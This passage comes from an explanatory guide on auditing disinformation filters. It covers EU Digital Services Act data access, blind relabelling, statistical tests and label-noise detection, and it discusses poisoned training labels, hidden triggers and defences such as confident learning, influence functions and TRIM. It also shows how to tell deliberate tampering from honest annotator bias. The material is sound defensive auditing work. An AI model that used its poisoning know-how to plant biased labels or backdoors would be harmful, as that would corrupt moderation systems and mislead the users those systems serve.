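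The Act doesn't prescribe a test of topic false positive rates for the independent audits. The platform hires and pays the auditor, who checks whether it has met its obligations. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that these documents don't address whether companies keep users safe. Child protection dominated the 2026 reports. Some auditors do contradict their clients. FTI Consulting, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

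Platforms' own reports seldom include the figures needed to calculate an error rate. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic videos on the platform. The count also does not show how many labels were wrong.

A dispute over scam advertising suggests that a weak assessment can last for years. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), the European Commission faulted Meta's assessment of the risk from scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. It found that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding. If it stands, several yearly rounds of assessment and audit failed to fix a problem that involved millions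 of ads. A filter's errors on one political topic would be much harder to notice.

Researchers can use Article 40 of the Act to ask for data themselves. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of reactions to them. For data that isn't public, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and their project and then sends the platform a formal request. The second route is more valuable for an audit because it could in principle yield the scores, thresholds and reviewers' decisions that a tester can't see. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

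Researcher access has been slow to arrive. On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The deadline falls in January 2027, more than three years after X closed its free service. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026), reporting on a September talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, describes Article 40 as helpful but not a perfect solution. Hartmann and colleagues also found a gap in the data access rules, which bound Google but not its offshoot Jigsaw, even though other companies used Jigsaw's scores to moderate comments.

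When a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules, the Act also requires it to tell the user why and whether it used automated means. An auditor who publishes test posts in the EU should receive these statements. They can reveal a demotion that would otherwise be invisible, and help to separate the filter's decisions from those of human reviewers.

Online platforms, except for the smallest companies, must also send these statements to a public database run by the Commission. Each entry gives the kind of restriction, the grounds for it and the role of automation, but not the post itself. Researchers can use the database to spot, for instance, a sudden rise in election-related restrictions. They can't use it to calculate a false positive rate, because it doesn't show which restricted posts were true or how many true posts the platform left alone.

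Users can challenge a decision through the platform's complaints system. The European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta had agreed to make its reporting and complaints systems on Facebook and Instagram easy to access. Easier appeals should reveal more wrongful flags. But appeals remain subject to the selection bias described earlier, so an auditor still needs matched pairs to compare one topic with another.

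## Examining the training labels from inside

An auditor with access to the operator's systems can examine the training labels, the provenance record and the model. The auditor can then look for the cause of a high false positive rate on a topic, starting by checking whether that topic's labels are correct.

### Relabelling a random sample blind

The most reliable check is to have people judge a sample of the training posts again. The politically mixed panel that builds the reference set can do this under the same blind conditions, and it also shouldn't know who supplied each label. It judges each post by the guidelines and evidence available when the post was labelled. The auditor mixes posts from different batches so that the panel can't guess which are under suspicion, and adds some posts already known to be true or false to measure the panel's error rate.

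In the earlier example, 400 of 100,200 training posts concern the recount, so a simple random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 12 of them. The auditor therefore stratifies the sample, dividing the training set by topic, label source and date and drawing from each part separately. Ten topics, five sources and four quarters make 200 parts, and checking 300 labels in each would take 60,000 judgements. The auditor can reduce this work by first checking 30 labels from each part, then drawing 300 new ones from any part with an unusual number of errors.

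Checking every label is possible but slow. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven volunteer students spent about two years reviewing all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents sorted into types such as letters, memos and invoices. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. An earlier check of a sample of 16,000 had given an error rate of 9.8% for the training documents, slightly below the 10.45% found in the full review, so a sample is good enough to find a bad batch. The students saw each document's existing label while judging whether it fitted, which may have made them readier to accept it. A panel that labels documents without seeing the existing labels avoids that risk.

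### Testing the direction of the errors

Suppose the auditor checks two contractors' labels on the recount. Each batch of 300 has 150 posts labelled "factual" and 150 labelled "disinformation".

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels checked | 300 | 300 |
| Labels the panel overturned | 18 (6%) | 63 (21%) |
| From "disinformation" to "factual" | 9 | 58 |
| From "factual" to "disinformation" | 9 | 5 |

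Allowing for chance in the sampling, the true error rate is probably between 4% and 9% in batch A and between 17% and 26% in batch B. Hurried work could explain batch B's higher rate, but careless mistakes should go in both directions about equally, as they do in batch A.

The binomial test measures how surprising the imbalance in batch B is. If each of n overturned labels is equally likely to go either way, the probability that exactly k of them go from "disinformation" to "factual" is:

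P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities for 58 through 63 gives 7,666,240 / 2⁶³, which is less than one in a trillion.

This calculation uses even odds, which depend on the make-up of the batch. If 240 of the 300 labels had been "disinformation", about 80% of the corrections to random slips would go in that direction. The probability of 58 or more would then be about 0.8%, so one or two batches in 200 would look that lopsided by chance. The test also treats every label as a separate decision. If matching software attached one mistaken fact-check to 58 posts, the batch contains one error repeated 58 times, so the auditor should count claims as well as posts.

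A tiny probability rules out random slips but not an honest misunderstanding. Larson and Leach's reviewers changed 3,253 labels from "letter" to "memo" and only 92 the other way. The original collection had never defined the boundary between the two.

### Comparing each label with those of similar posts

A sample shows which batches are bad but misses most of the individual false labels. To find more of them, an auditor can use software to rank every label by how suspicious it looks and have people check the list from the top.

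The oldest method compares each label with those of the most similar posts. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used it in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* to correct labels automatically, which is known as label sanitisation. For each training example, their program finds the k nearest neighbours, the k examples with the most similar numerical features. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a set threshold, the program assigns that label to the example.

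Label sanitisation was tested on three small classification tasks, including spam detection, with 100 training examples each. Falsifying 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 to 6. Sanitisation brought the error rate back close to its original level, but it did slight harm when there were no false labels.

The method relies on a false label standing out among its neighbours. In the recount example it doesn't, because 220 of the 400 posts on the topic have the label "disinformation" and 200 of those labels are false. If a post's neighbours are typical of the topic, 55% of them are labelled "disinformation". With a threshold of 50%, the program would leave the false labels alone and change the 180 correct "factual" labels to "disinformation". Paudice and colleagues left it to future research to study cases where false labels reinforce one another.

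The neighbour check also depends on which model supplies the numbers used to measure similarity. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested the check with different models on 50,000 photographs, 3% of which had false labels meant to plant a hidden trigger. When the numbers came from a model trained on the false labels, a randomly chosen false label looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one only 54.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With a public image model that had never seen the labels, the figure was 96.7%. The first model had learned to fit the false labels, so pictures with false labels ended up close to the class they had been assigned to.

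An auditor should therefore measure similarity with a general language model that has never seen the operator's labels, rather than with the operator's own filter. This may help less with posts than with photographs, because it is harder to tell from a post's wording whether it is true than to tell from a photograph what it shows. In the photograph experiment, false labels were also a minority of each class, so correctly labelled neighbours outnumbered them.

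### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for labels that contradict a model's firm predictions. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe the usual procedure, which has four steps:

1. Divide the training set into several parts. Train a model on all but one part and use it to score the posts in the part left out, then repeat until every post has a score from a model that never saw its label.
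2. For each label, average the probability that the models gave it on posts that have that label. This average becomes the threshold for a confident prediction.
3. Count the posts whose probability for the other label exceeds that label's threshold.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and list the most doubtful ones first.

Suppose the average is 0.80 for "disinformation" and 0.90 for "factual". A post labelled "disinformation" with a score of 0.05 has a 0.95 probability of being factual, which is above 0.90, so the program lists it. Posts about the recount score about 0.55, which gives them a 0.45 probability of being factual. Both figures are below their thresholds, so the program lists none of these posts, whether their labels are right or wrong.

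Standard confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls this class-conditional noise and contrasts it with noise that varies from one example to the next. Concentrated false labels are an extreme case of the second kind. In the recount example, 200 of the 380 factual posts on the topic are falsely labeled, while factual posts on other subjects may have almost no false labels.

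To measure how much this can matter, Larson and Leach applied confident learning to 40,000 of their documents, using eleven models, and compared the results with the human review. The review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. Confident learning found between 10.5% and 22.8% of those, depending on the model. The most accurate model found the fewest, probably because it had learned the mistaken conventions best. About half of the labels the method flagged were wrong, so its list is still useful to a reviewer, but a short list is not evidence that the labels are sound.

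Newer variants follow a model's predictions throughout training, since models tend to learn common patterns before they memorise odd examples. Pickler and colleagues compared many of these methods on image and tabular data, and none was best in every case. The most consistent one averages the model's probabilities over all of training, then measures how far the assigned label falls below the most probable alternative. Their tests covered random errors, systematic confusion between classes and real labelling mistakes, but not errors concentrated on one subject. If half the labels on a topic are false, the model has no correct common pattern to learn first.

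### Tracing a wrong verdict to training examples

If an outside test has already found true posts that the filter flags, the auditor can work backwards from them. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test post would change if a particular training example counted slightly more:

influence = −g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(training)

Each g is a gradient, a list of how quickly the loss on that post changes as each weight grows. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss over the whole training set curves, and its inverse adjusts for how strongly the other examples constrain each weight. A positive result means the training example worsened the filter's prediction on the test post.

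For the phrase-list filter, leaving out H gives a rough version that is easy to work out by hand:

influence ≈ −(test score − true label) × (training score − training label) × (shared phrases + 1)

Suppose a true post about the recount has a score of 0.55. A training post with the same score, the label "disinformation" and three phrases in common has an influence on it of −0.55 × −0.45 × 4 = +0.99. If the training post were labelled "factual", its influence would be −0.55 × 0.55 × 4 = −1.21. A post on another subject labelled "disinformation", with a score of 0.9 and no shared phrases, has an influence of +0.06.

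This method handles concentrated labels better than the previous two because it starts from posts whose truth the auditor already knows. It would direct the auditor to the 220 recount posts labelled "disinformation". But 20 of those labels are correct and can have the same influence as the false ones, so the panel still has to read the posts.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested the idea on errors that affected only one class. They changed 20% of the handwritten nines in a training set to fours, then ranked the training examples by their influence on the model's mistakes. One cut-off flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.4% of the others. On chest X-rays, where they hid 20% of the cases of one disease, the false labels were much harder to separate from the rest. In one example, three of the ten most harmful training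 images had a false label.

The calculation is too large to do exactly for a big model. For the X-rays, Jørgensen and colleagues used only the model's last layer, which may explain part of the weaker result. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that the results also depend on which change to the training set the estimate is meant to represent. It checks its rankings by removing the top 10% of examples and retraining, a sensible precaution for auditors too.

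A shortcut called self-influence needs no test posts. It measures how much each training example lowers the loss on itself, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, and a high value suggests that the model learned that example as an exception. *Integrated Influence* (2025) attributes the method's success to randomly chosen errors differing from one another. But two hundred false labels on the same subject have much in common, so they reinforce each other and each one looks less like an exception.

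For simple linear filters, an auditor can also look for the smallest set of training labels that, if changed, would reverse a verdict. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives an example in which changing two labels out of thousands causes a classifier to mistake one handwritten digit for another. The paper suggests that users could check such labels and contest the decision if any were wrong. A small set shows that the verdict is fragile, but a verdict can be fragile even when nobody has poisoned the labels.

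### Estimating each annotator's reliability by topic

If several people labelled each post and the operator kept their votes, the auditor can examine the annotators instead of the posts. The standard model for this comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It starts with a provisional label for each post, usually the majority vote, and uses these labels to estimate how often each annotator mistakes one label for the other. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

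Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first labels a post "factual" and the other two label it "disinformation". If both labels are equally common, the odds in favour of "factual" are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1, even though the majority chose "disinformation".

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when annotators make different kinds of mistakes. The model can also handle a few hostile annotators. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), two of twelve annotators were adversarial and each item received five votes. The model recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote.

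An overall reliability figure can hide false labels on one topic. An annotator who labels 4,900 ordinary posts with 95% accuracy and gets all 100 posts about a recount wrong is still right 93.1% of the time. The auditor should estimate reliability separately for each topic, although this leaves fewer votes for each estimate.

Even then, the model can rate the wrong annotators as reliable. It assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and *STABLEVAL* (2026), which presents a related method, warns that shared biases or social influence can break that assumption. If three of the five people who label recount posts always give the same false answer, the majority vote is false from the start. The model would rate those three as highly reliable and the two honest annotators as almost always wrong.

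Honest disagreement causes a similar problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested the model on safety ratings of conversations and found that it treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence. On political posts, people may also agree because they are on the same side. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that any model that equates consistency with quality will rate a predictable partisan as reliable.

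Their alternative, designed for the ratings that decide which Community Notes appear on X, separates the two:

rating = average + rater's generosity + (rater's sensitivity × note's quality) + (rater's side × note's side) + chance

The current system treats every rater as equally sensitive to a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues estimate this sensitivity for each rater, giving more weight to those whose scores follow quality after the effect of their politics is removed. On heavily rated notes from the months before the 2024 US election, their method matched the current system's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. But it gives each rater a single sensitivity for all subjects, so someone who rates fairly except on the recount would still appear trustworthy.

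The auditor can avoid these problems by using the blind sample to compare each annotator's past votes with the panel's verdicts on the same posts. Those verdicts do not depend on what the other annotators thought.

### Letting software remove the suspect labels

Some defences delete suspicious training examples automatically, without a human check. In experiments first published in 2020, Jagielski and colleagues tested four of them against false labels concentrated on one group. Two of the four, TRIM and SEVER, repeatedly train a model, remove suspicious examples and train again. TRIM removes the examples with the highest loss, while SEVER removes those whose gradients pull the model unusually hard in one direction. The researchers gave both programs the exact number of false examples to look for, which a real operator wouldn't know.

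The table shows the target damage to four groups in a task of classifying faces by gender. Each group had twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | −2 points | 17 points |
| 2 | 31 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 29 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| 4 | 24 points | 26 points | 18 points |

TRIM repaired the first group completely and made the fourth slightly worse. On the movie reviews, it made no difference to the partly trained classifier and reduced the damage to the fully trained one by only about 8%.

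The other two defences examine the model's internal representation of each example. Activation clustering splits the examples with the same label into clusters and removes a cluster that looks out of place. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the representations of these examples vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. On the faces, activation clustering found every false example but also discarded a lot of genuine data, removing 25.7% of the training set in total. Target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral signatures removed 15% of the movie reviews and caught 13.3% of the false ones, slightly fewer than random deletion would be expected to catch.

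Filtering can also remove honest points instead of false ones. Jagielski and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with three groups of 20 honest points and added 30 false points to one group. The model learned the false label for that group, so that group's honest points had the highest loss. TRIM removed them, which made the bias worse.

The same would happen with the recount. At a score of 0.55, a post labelled "disinformation" has a loss of 0.60 and a post labelled "factual" has a loss of 0.80. A program that deletes the posts with the highest losses on the topic would delete the correctly labelled ones first. After it removed 100 of them, the score would be 220/300, or 0.73, and every post about the recount would get a warning.

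Dey and Islam's experiments suggest that the poisoned model's representation of the pictures was part of the problem. They compared three older defences, which rely on that model, with a newer check that uses the public image model to compare each picture with the average picture in every class. In catching 90% of a set of false labels that mostly marked trucks as deer, the older defences lost between 8,555 and 11,145 correctly labelled pictures, while the newer check lost 69.

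The researchers then retrained the classifier on the pictures left after the newer check had deleted about 6% of them. After retraining, the hidden trigger worked 0.2% of the time, down from 99.7%. When the mislabeled pictures were mostly dogs labeled as cats, which look more alike than trucks and deer, the trigger still worked 24.3% of the time. True and false posts about a recount are probably also similar to each other, so the check may work less well on them.

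A method that ranks false labels well may still leave the model badly damaged. On the dog pictures, confident learning ranked a random false label above a random correct one 95.9% of the time, and the newer check did so 95.1% of the time. But when each method deleted the same number of pictures, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the newer check. The ranking percentages cover the whole list, but each method deletes only the top of it. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a defence by the retrained model.

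### Retraining without the suspect source

The auditor's most direct test of a suspect label source is to remove its labels, retrain the filter and measure the topic false positive rate on the reference set. If the rate falls sharply, those labels were causing the wrong verdicts.

The new filter must start from the original language model, because the current filter's weights have already been trained on the labels. Everything else should stay the same, including the training settings and the thresholds. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so one run of each version isn't enough. In Dey and Islam's experiment with the dog pictures, the 24.3% was an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

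Removing labels can change a filter even if the labels were sound, simply because it has less to learn from. As a control, the auditor trains another version without an equal number of labels from other sources. These should have the same mix of "factual" and "disinformation" and, where enough exist, concern the same topic or a similar one. The results might look like this, with invented figures averaged over five runs:

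| Training set | True recount posts flagged | Recount disinformation missed | Other true posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Without the suspect source | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| Without an equal number of other labels | 39% | 10% | 2% |

Removing "disinformation" labels tends to make a filter more lenient, whether or not the labels were correct. The middle column therefore shows whether the filter now misses more disinformation. If the suspect source's labels had been mostly correct, it would miss much more. It misses hardly any more, so the labels were doing harm without helping to catch false posts.

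Training time depends on the filter. Dey and Islam's small image classifier took just under an hour to train, but a large language model can take far longer. Testing 20 sources with five runs each means training the filter 100 times, so it makes sense to choose a few sources first, using the blind sample and the rankings. A smaller model would train faster, but the experiments with different model sizes showed that it may not reveal the damage.

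Testing sources one at a time can fail when two of them supplied false labels. Suppose each added 200 posts about the recount, all labelled "disinformation", so that 420 of the 600 posts on the topic carry that label and the score is 0.70. Removing either source alone lowers the score to 220/400, or 0.55, so at a threshold of 0.5 the filter still flags every post on the topic. Removing both lowers it to 0.10. The auditor should therefore compare scores as well as verdicts. If removing one source lowers the scores but leaves the posts flagged, the auditor should retrain without combinations of suspect sources.

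## Telling deliberate tampering from ordinary labelling error

Retraining can show that one source's labels made the filter flag true posts about the recount, but not why those labels were wrong. The annotators may have been careless or biased, or they may have followed a bad instruction. Someone may have falsified the labels to change the filter. An auditor who confuses bias with sabotage can accuse innocent people or leave a saboteur in place.

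### Four kinds of label error

Random error affects every label with the same probability, as when annotators sometimes click the wrong button. The probability of class-dependent error depends on the correct label. For example, cautious annotators might mark a fifth of all factual posts as disinformation, whatever the subject, and never mark disinformation as factual. The probability of content-dependent error depends on what a post is about or how its author wrote it. Adversarial error comes from a person who chooses which labels to falsify.

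Filters can survive a great deal of random error. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner whose labels each have the same probability η of being reversed, independently of one another. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule that is wrong about a share d of posts disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the label is wrong and the rule right. The expected share of disagreements is therefore:

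d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has a d of zero, so it disagrees only with the reversed labels, which are a share η of the total. Every other rule disagrees with more labels, as long as η is below one half. If 10% of the labels are reversed, a rule that is wrong about 5% of posts disagrees with 14% of the labels, compared with 10% for the correct rule. If 40% are reversed, the figures are 41% and 40%. The learner then needs about 16 times as many examples to detect the difference, but with enough examples it will still choose the correct rule. Angluin and Laird add that searching for the best rule can be impractically slow.

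The same formula gives the effect of random error on the recount. Before anyone added false labels, the topic had 200 posts, 20 of them labelled "disinformation", and a score of 0.10. Reversing 10% of all 100,000 labels at random turns about 18 of the topic's "factual" labels into "disinformation" and 2 of its "disinformation" labels into "factual". The topic then has 36 "disinformation" labels out of 200, a score of 0.18. Random error can push the score towards 0.5 but never past it. The 200 concentrated false labels raised it to 0.55, although they were fifty times fewer than the 10,000 random reversals.

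Adversarial error is much harder to tolerate. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) gives an adversary control of each example with a fixed probability. The adversary knows the correct rule and can replace the examples it controls with any others, under any labels. The paper proves that no learner, however much data or computing power it has, can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the adversary controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For 90% accuracy, that limit is about 9%.

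Their proof constructs two opposite truths that produce identical data, much like the reversed copies in Jagielski and colleagues' later theorem. If 200 of 100,000 honest posts are about the recount and the adversary adds 200 reversed copies, the adversary's share of the data is 200/100,200. This equals ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the recount's share of the honest posts, 0.2%.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two models of an adversary who corrupts training data. In the malicious noise model, the adversary can alter posts as well as labels, but only in a random selection of examples. The adversary in the nasty noise model can also choose which examples to corrupt. Someone who falsifies the labels on one topic chooses the examples but leaves the posts alone, so neither model fits label poisoning exactly.

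The table compares the four kinds of error on two topics, the recount and road repairs. On each topic, 10% of the posts are really disinformation.

| Kind of error | Invented example | Score for recount posts | Score for road repair posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% of all labels reversed | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Class-dependent | 20% of all factual posts labelled "disinformation" | 0.28 | 0.28 |
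| Content-dependent | Half of the factual recount posts labelled "disinformation" | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial | 200 false labels added on the recount | 0.55 | 0.10 |

An auditor can distinguish random and class-dependent error from poisoning by comparing topics. But honest content-dependent error gives the same scores as poisoning, so the auditor needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

### Annotators' beliefs

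Research on offensive language shows that honest annotators can produce concentrated errors. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators of widely used tweet collections were more likely to label a tweet offensive if it contained features of African American English. Classifiers learned the association, and one wrongly flagged about 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users.

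In a separate experiment, the researchers told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, or prompted them to consider the author's likely race. These annotators were significantly less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. This suggests that an auditor can test for tampering by giving annotators clearer instructions. If most of the errors disappear, the annotators probably lacked information and were not trying to distort the filter.

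For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate the same 15 posts, and 173 people to rate a larger set of about 570. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A contractor who happened to recruit mostly from one political group could therefore deliver labels with a strong, consistent but unintended slant.

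A later study, Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), supports the general point. It used 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race. The annotators' backgrounds, including their education, played a significant part in their judgements. The study covered several language tasks but did not repeat the dialect experiment.

Offensiveness is partly a matter of taste, but a disinformation filter needs labels about facts. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws and colleagues (2022) found that paid workers tended to overestimate how truthful statements were, and that their belief in science, their feelings about a statement and their overconfidence could all affect their verdicts. A general tendency to believe statements would make a filter too lenient, so it can't explain why a filter flags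 true posts, but a strong dislike of one side's claims might explain it.

Having several people vote on each post doesn't remove a bias they share. If five annotators each mislabel a random 10% of posts, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if they share a bias and each rejects a certain kind of true post 60% of the time, the majority rejects it 68% of the time. Like-minded people who have never spoken to each other can therefore reach a unanimous or near-unanimous wrong verdict, so such a verdict is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

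### Vague guidelines, outdated fact-checks and keyword lists

Many concentrated errors begin with the instructions or tools that an operator gives its annotators. Suppose the guidelines ask them to label posts that "undermine confidence in the election" as disinformation. A true post about the corrected recount total might well do that, so a conscientious annotator could label it disinformation. The errors would start when the guidelines took effect and appear at every contractor that used them. The auditor can give the same guidelines to new annotators and see whether they make the same mistakes.

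An outdated fact-check produces false labels even if the fact-checker made no mistake. Suppose a fact-check reports that a recount found no errors, and the county later certifies a corrected total. If matching software keeps applying the old verdict, it will label true posts about the new total "disinformation". All of these labels will point to the same fact-check article.

Keyword lists produce a different kind of error. An operator might automatically label every post containing "ballots were destroyed" as disinformation because a false claim with those words is circulating. This would also mislabel the county's denial, "no ballots were destroyed". An auditor can run the list over the batch to see which of the wrong labels it reproduces. If it reproduces nearly all of them, the auditor still has to find out who added the phrase and why.

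These checks can show that a suspicious pattern has an ordinary cause. In the suspect batch described earlier, the panel changed 58 labels from "disinformation" to "factual" and only 5 the other way. Suppose the auditor traces 41 of the 58 to an outdated fact-check and another 9 to a keyword list. That leaves 8 errors in one direction and 5 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, at least 8 of the 13 labels would change from "disinformation" to "factual" 29% of the time, so the remaining errors are little evidence of bias. The auditor should use the same procedure to remove errors in both directions, or the comparison will be unfair.

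Someone can deliberately misuse a mechanism that also causes innocent labelling errors, such as a keyword list or a guideline. A person with access to the keyword list could add a phrase because true posts contain it, to get those posts labelled as disinformation. The auditor therefore has to examine the history of the list or guideline as carefully as the history of the labels.

### When the operator orders biased labels

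In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples of content for a language model meant to pick out politically sensitive material. A security researcher had found it in an unsecured database on a Baidu server, with entries as recent as December 2024. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the dataset.

The material included complaints about rural poverty, a report about a corrupt Communist Party official and accounts of police extorting money from entrepreneurs. The instructions gave the highest priority to subjects that can lead to public protest, such as pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. The dataset's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term generally associated with censorship and propaganda in China.

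An annotator who marked a true story about police corruption as sensitive would have followed these instructions correctly, and the label would not be false, because "sensitive" does not mean "untrue". If an operator instead ordered annotators to label such stories "disinformation", the labels would be false but would still follow the operator's policy, so neither case is label poisoning.

Deliberate tampering and ordinary labelling error have the same effect on users, but the difference matters for deciding who is responsible and what to do. An operator can undo tampering by removing the false labels. If the labelling policy is the cause, however, new annotators will produce the same labels.

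Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an operator publishes neutral rules but secretly tells its annotators to reject true posts about one party. The labels still follow the operator's policy, although the operator has misled its users about it. But if a middle manager gives the order without authority and against the written guidelines, the manager is poisoning the labels, even if the annotators who obey believe the order is official. The auditor therefore needs to know who issued the instruction, who approved it and whether they had the power to change the rules.

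### How much a one-sided pattern proves

Suppose an auditor wants to know the probability that someone tampered with a batch whose labels on one topic are biased. Assume that 1 in 100 such batches involves tampering, and that a strongly one-sided pattern of errors appears in 80% of tampered batches and 10% of honestly biased ones.

Out of 10,000 biased batches, 100 would be tampered with, and 80 of those would show the pattern. Of the 9,900 with honest bias, 990 would also show it. The auditor would therefore find the pattern in 1,070 batches, 80 of them tampered with. Finding the pattern raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 7.5%, but honest bias is still far more likely.

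Now suppose the logs show that an account with no reason to touch the batch changed many of its labels at once. If this happens in 25% of tampered batches and 0.5% of honest ones, it is 50 times as likely under tampering. Bayes' rule combines the evidence by multiplying odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if tampered ÷ probability if honest)

The odds after seeing the pattern are 80 to 990, or about 0.081. Multiplying them by 50 gives odds of 4.04, or a probability of about 80%.

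The answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions:

| Biased batches that involve tampering | Honestly biased batches with a one-sided pattern | Probability of tampering after seeing the pattern | After the log evidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.8% | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 7.5% | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 47% | 98% |

The share of batches that involve tampering is the least certain number here, because operators discover only some cases. Tampering does happen to other filters, though. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google had seen at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is label poisoning of a deployed filter through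 user reports, but the filter was for spam and the aim was to let bad messages through.

An auditor can improve the other figures by studying batches whose history is known. If honest annotators often disagree along party lines, a one-sided pattern may well appear in 40% of honest batches, as in the third row. The auditor should therefore measure this rate on political topics, because batches about road repairs or weather would give too low a figure.

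Multiplying odds also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known. One-sided patterns in the labels and in the filter's scores are nearly the same observation, since the labels produced the scores. Counting both would exaggerate the evidence for tampering. Searching the logs widely can also exaggerate it, as can testing many topics. If the auditor looks for 100 unrelated oddities, each of which occurs in 0.5% of honest batches, about 39% of honest batches will show at least one.

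### What can count as evidence of intent

Tampering differs from error in intent, so the best evidence concerns what someone knew and did. The labels themselves can only suggest intent. Each item below makes tampering more likely if the auditor can rule out the innocent explanation beside it.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Someone changed correct labels on one topic after the votes were in | A bulk correction under a new guideline or fact-check |
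| An annotator labelled known check posts correctly but got similar ordinary posts wrong | The check posts were easier |
| Several accounts gave the same wrong verdicts within minutes from one device | Colleagues shared a workstation |
| An annotator accepted a claim about one party and rejected an equally documented claim about another | Sincere political bias |
| The errors continued after a supervisor explained the correct verdict | The annotator disagreed or never received the explanation |
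| Someone deleted or altered part of the provenance record | A routine deletion schedule or a move to a new system |
| Messages or payments refer to a plan to change the filter | A forgery or a joke taken out of context |

Messages and payments are the most direct evidence because they can show intent. Other evidence mostly shows that a person had the opportunity to tamper or knew that a label was wrong. Political opinions alone are very poor evidence. Sap and colleagues' work suggests that strong beliefs affect honest labels too, so an auditor should expect partisan annotators to make one-sided errors even without tampering.

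Knowing about an error is different from causing it on purpose. An operator may learn that its labels are biased and leave them uncorrected because fixing them is expensive. That can be negligent, and users may reasonably consider it worse than a mistake, but it does not show that anyone supplied the labels in order to change the filter. Two disputes over Meta's moderation depended largely on this distinction.

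### The Al-Aqsa hashtag and Arabic posts

In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Palestinian armed groups, many users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts. Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results while people were using it to discuss events at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to investigate, as the Oversight Board had recommended. BSR published its findings in September 2022 as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*.

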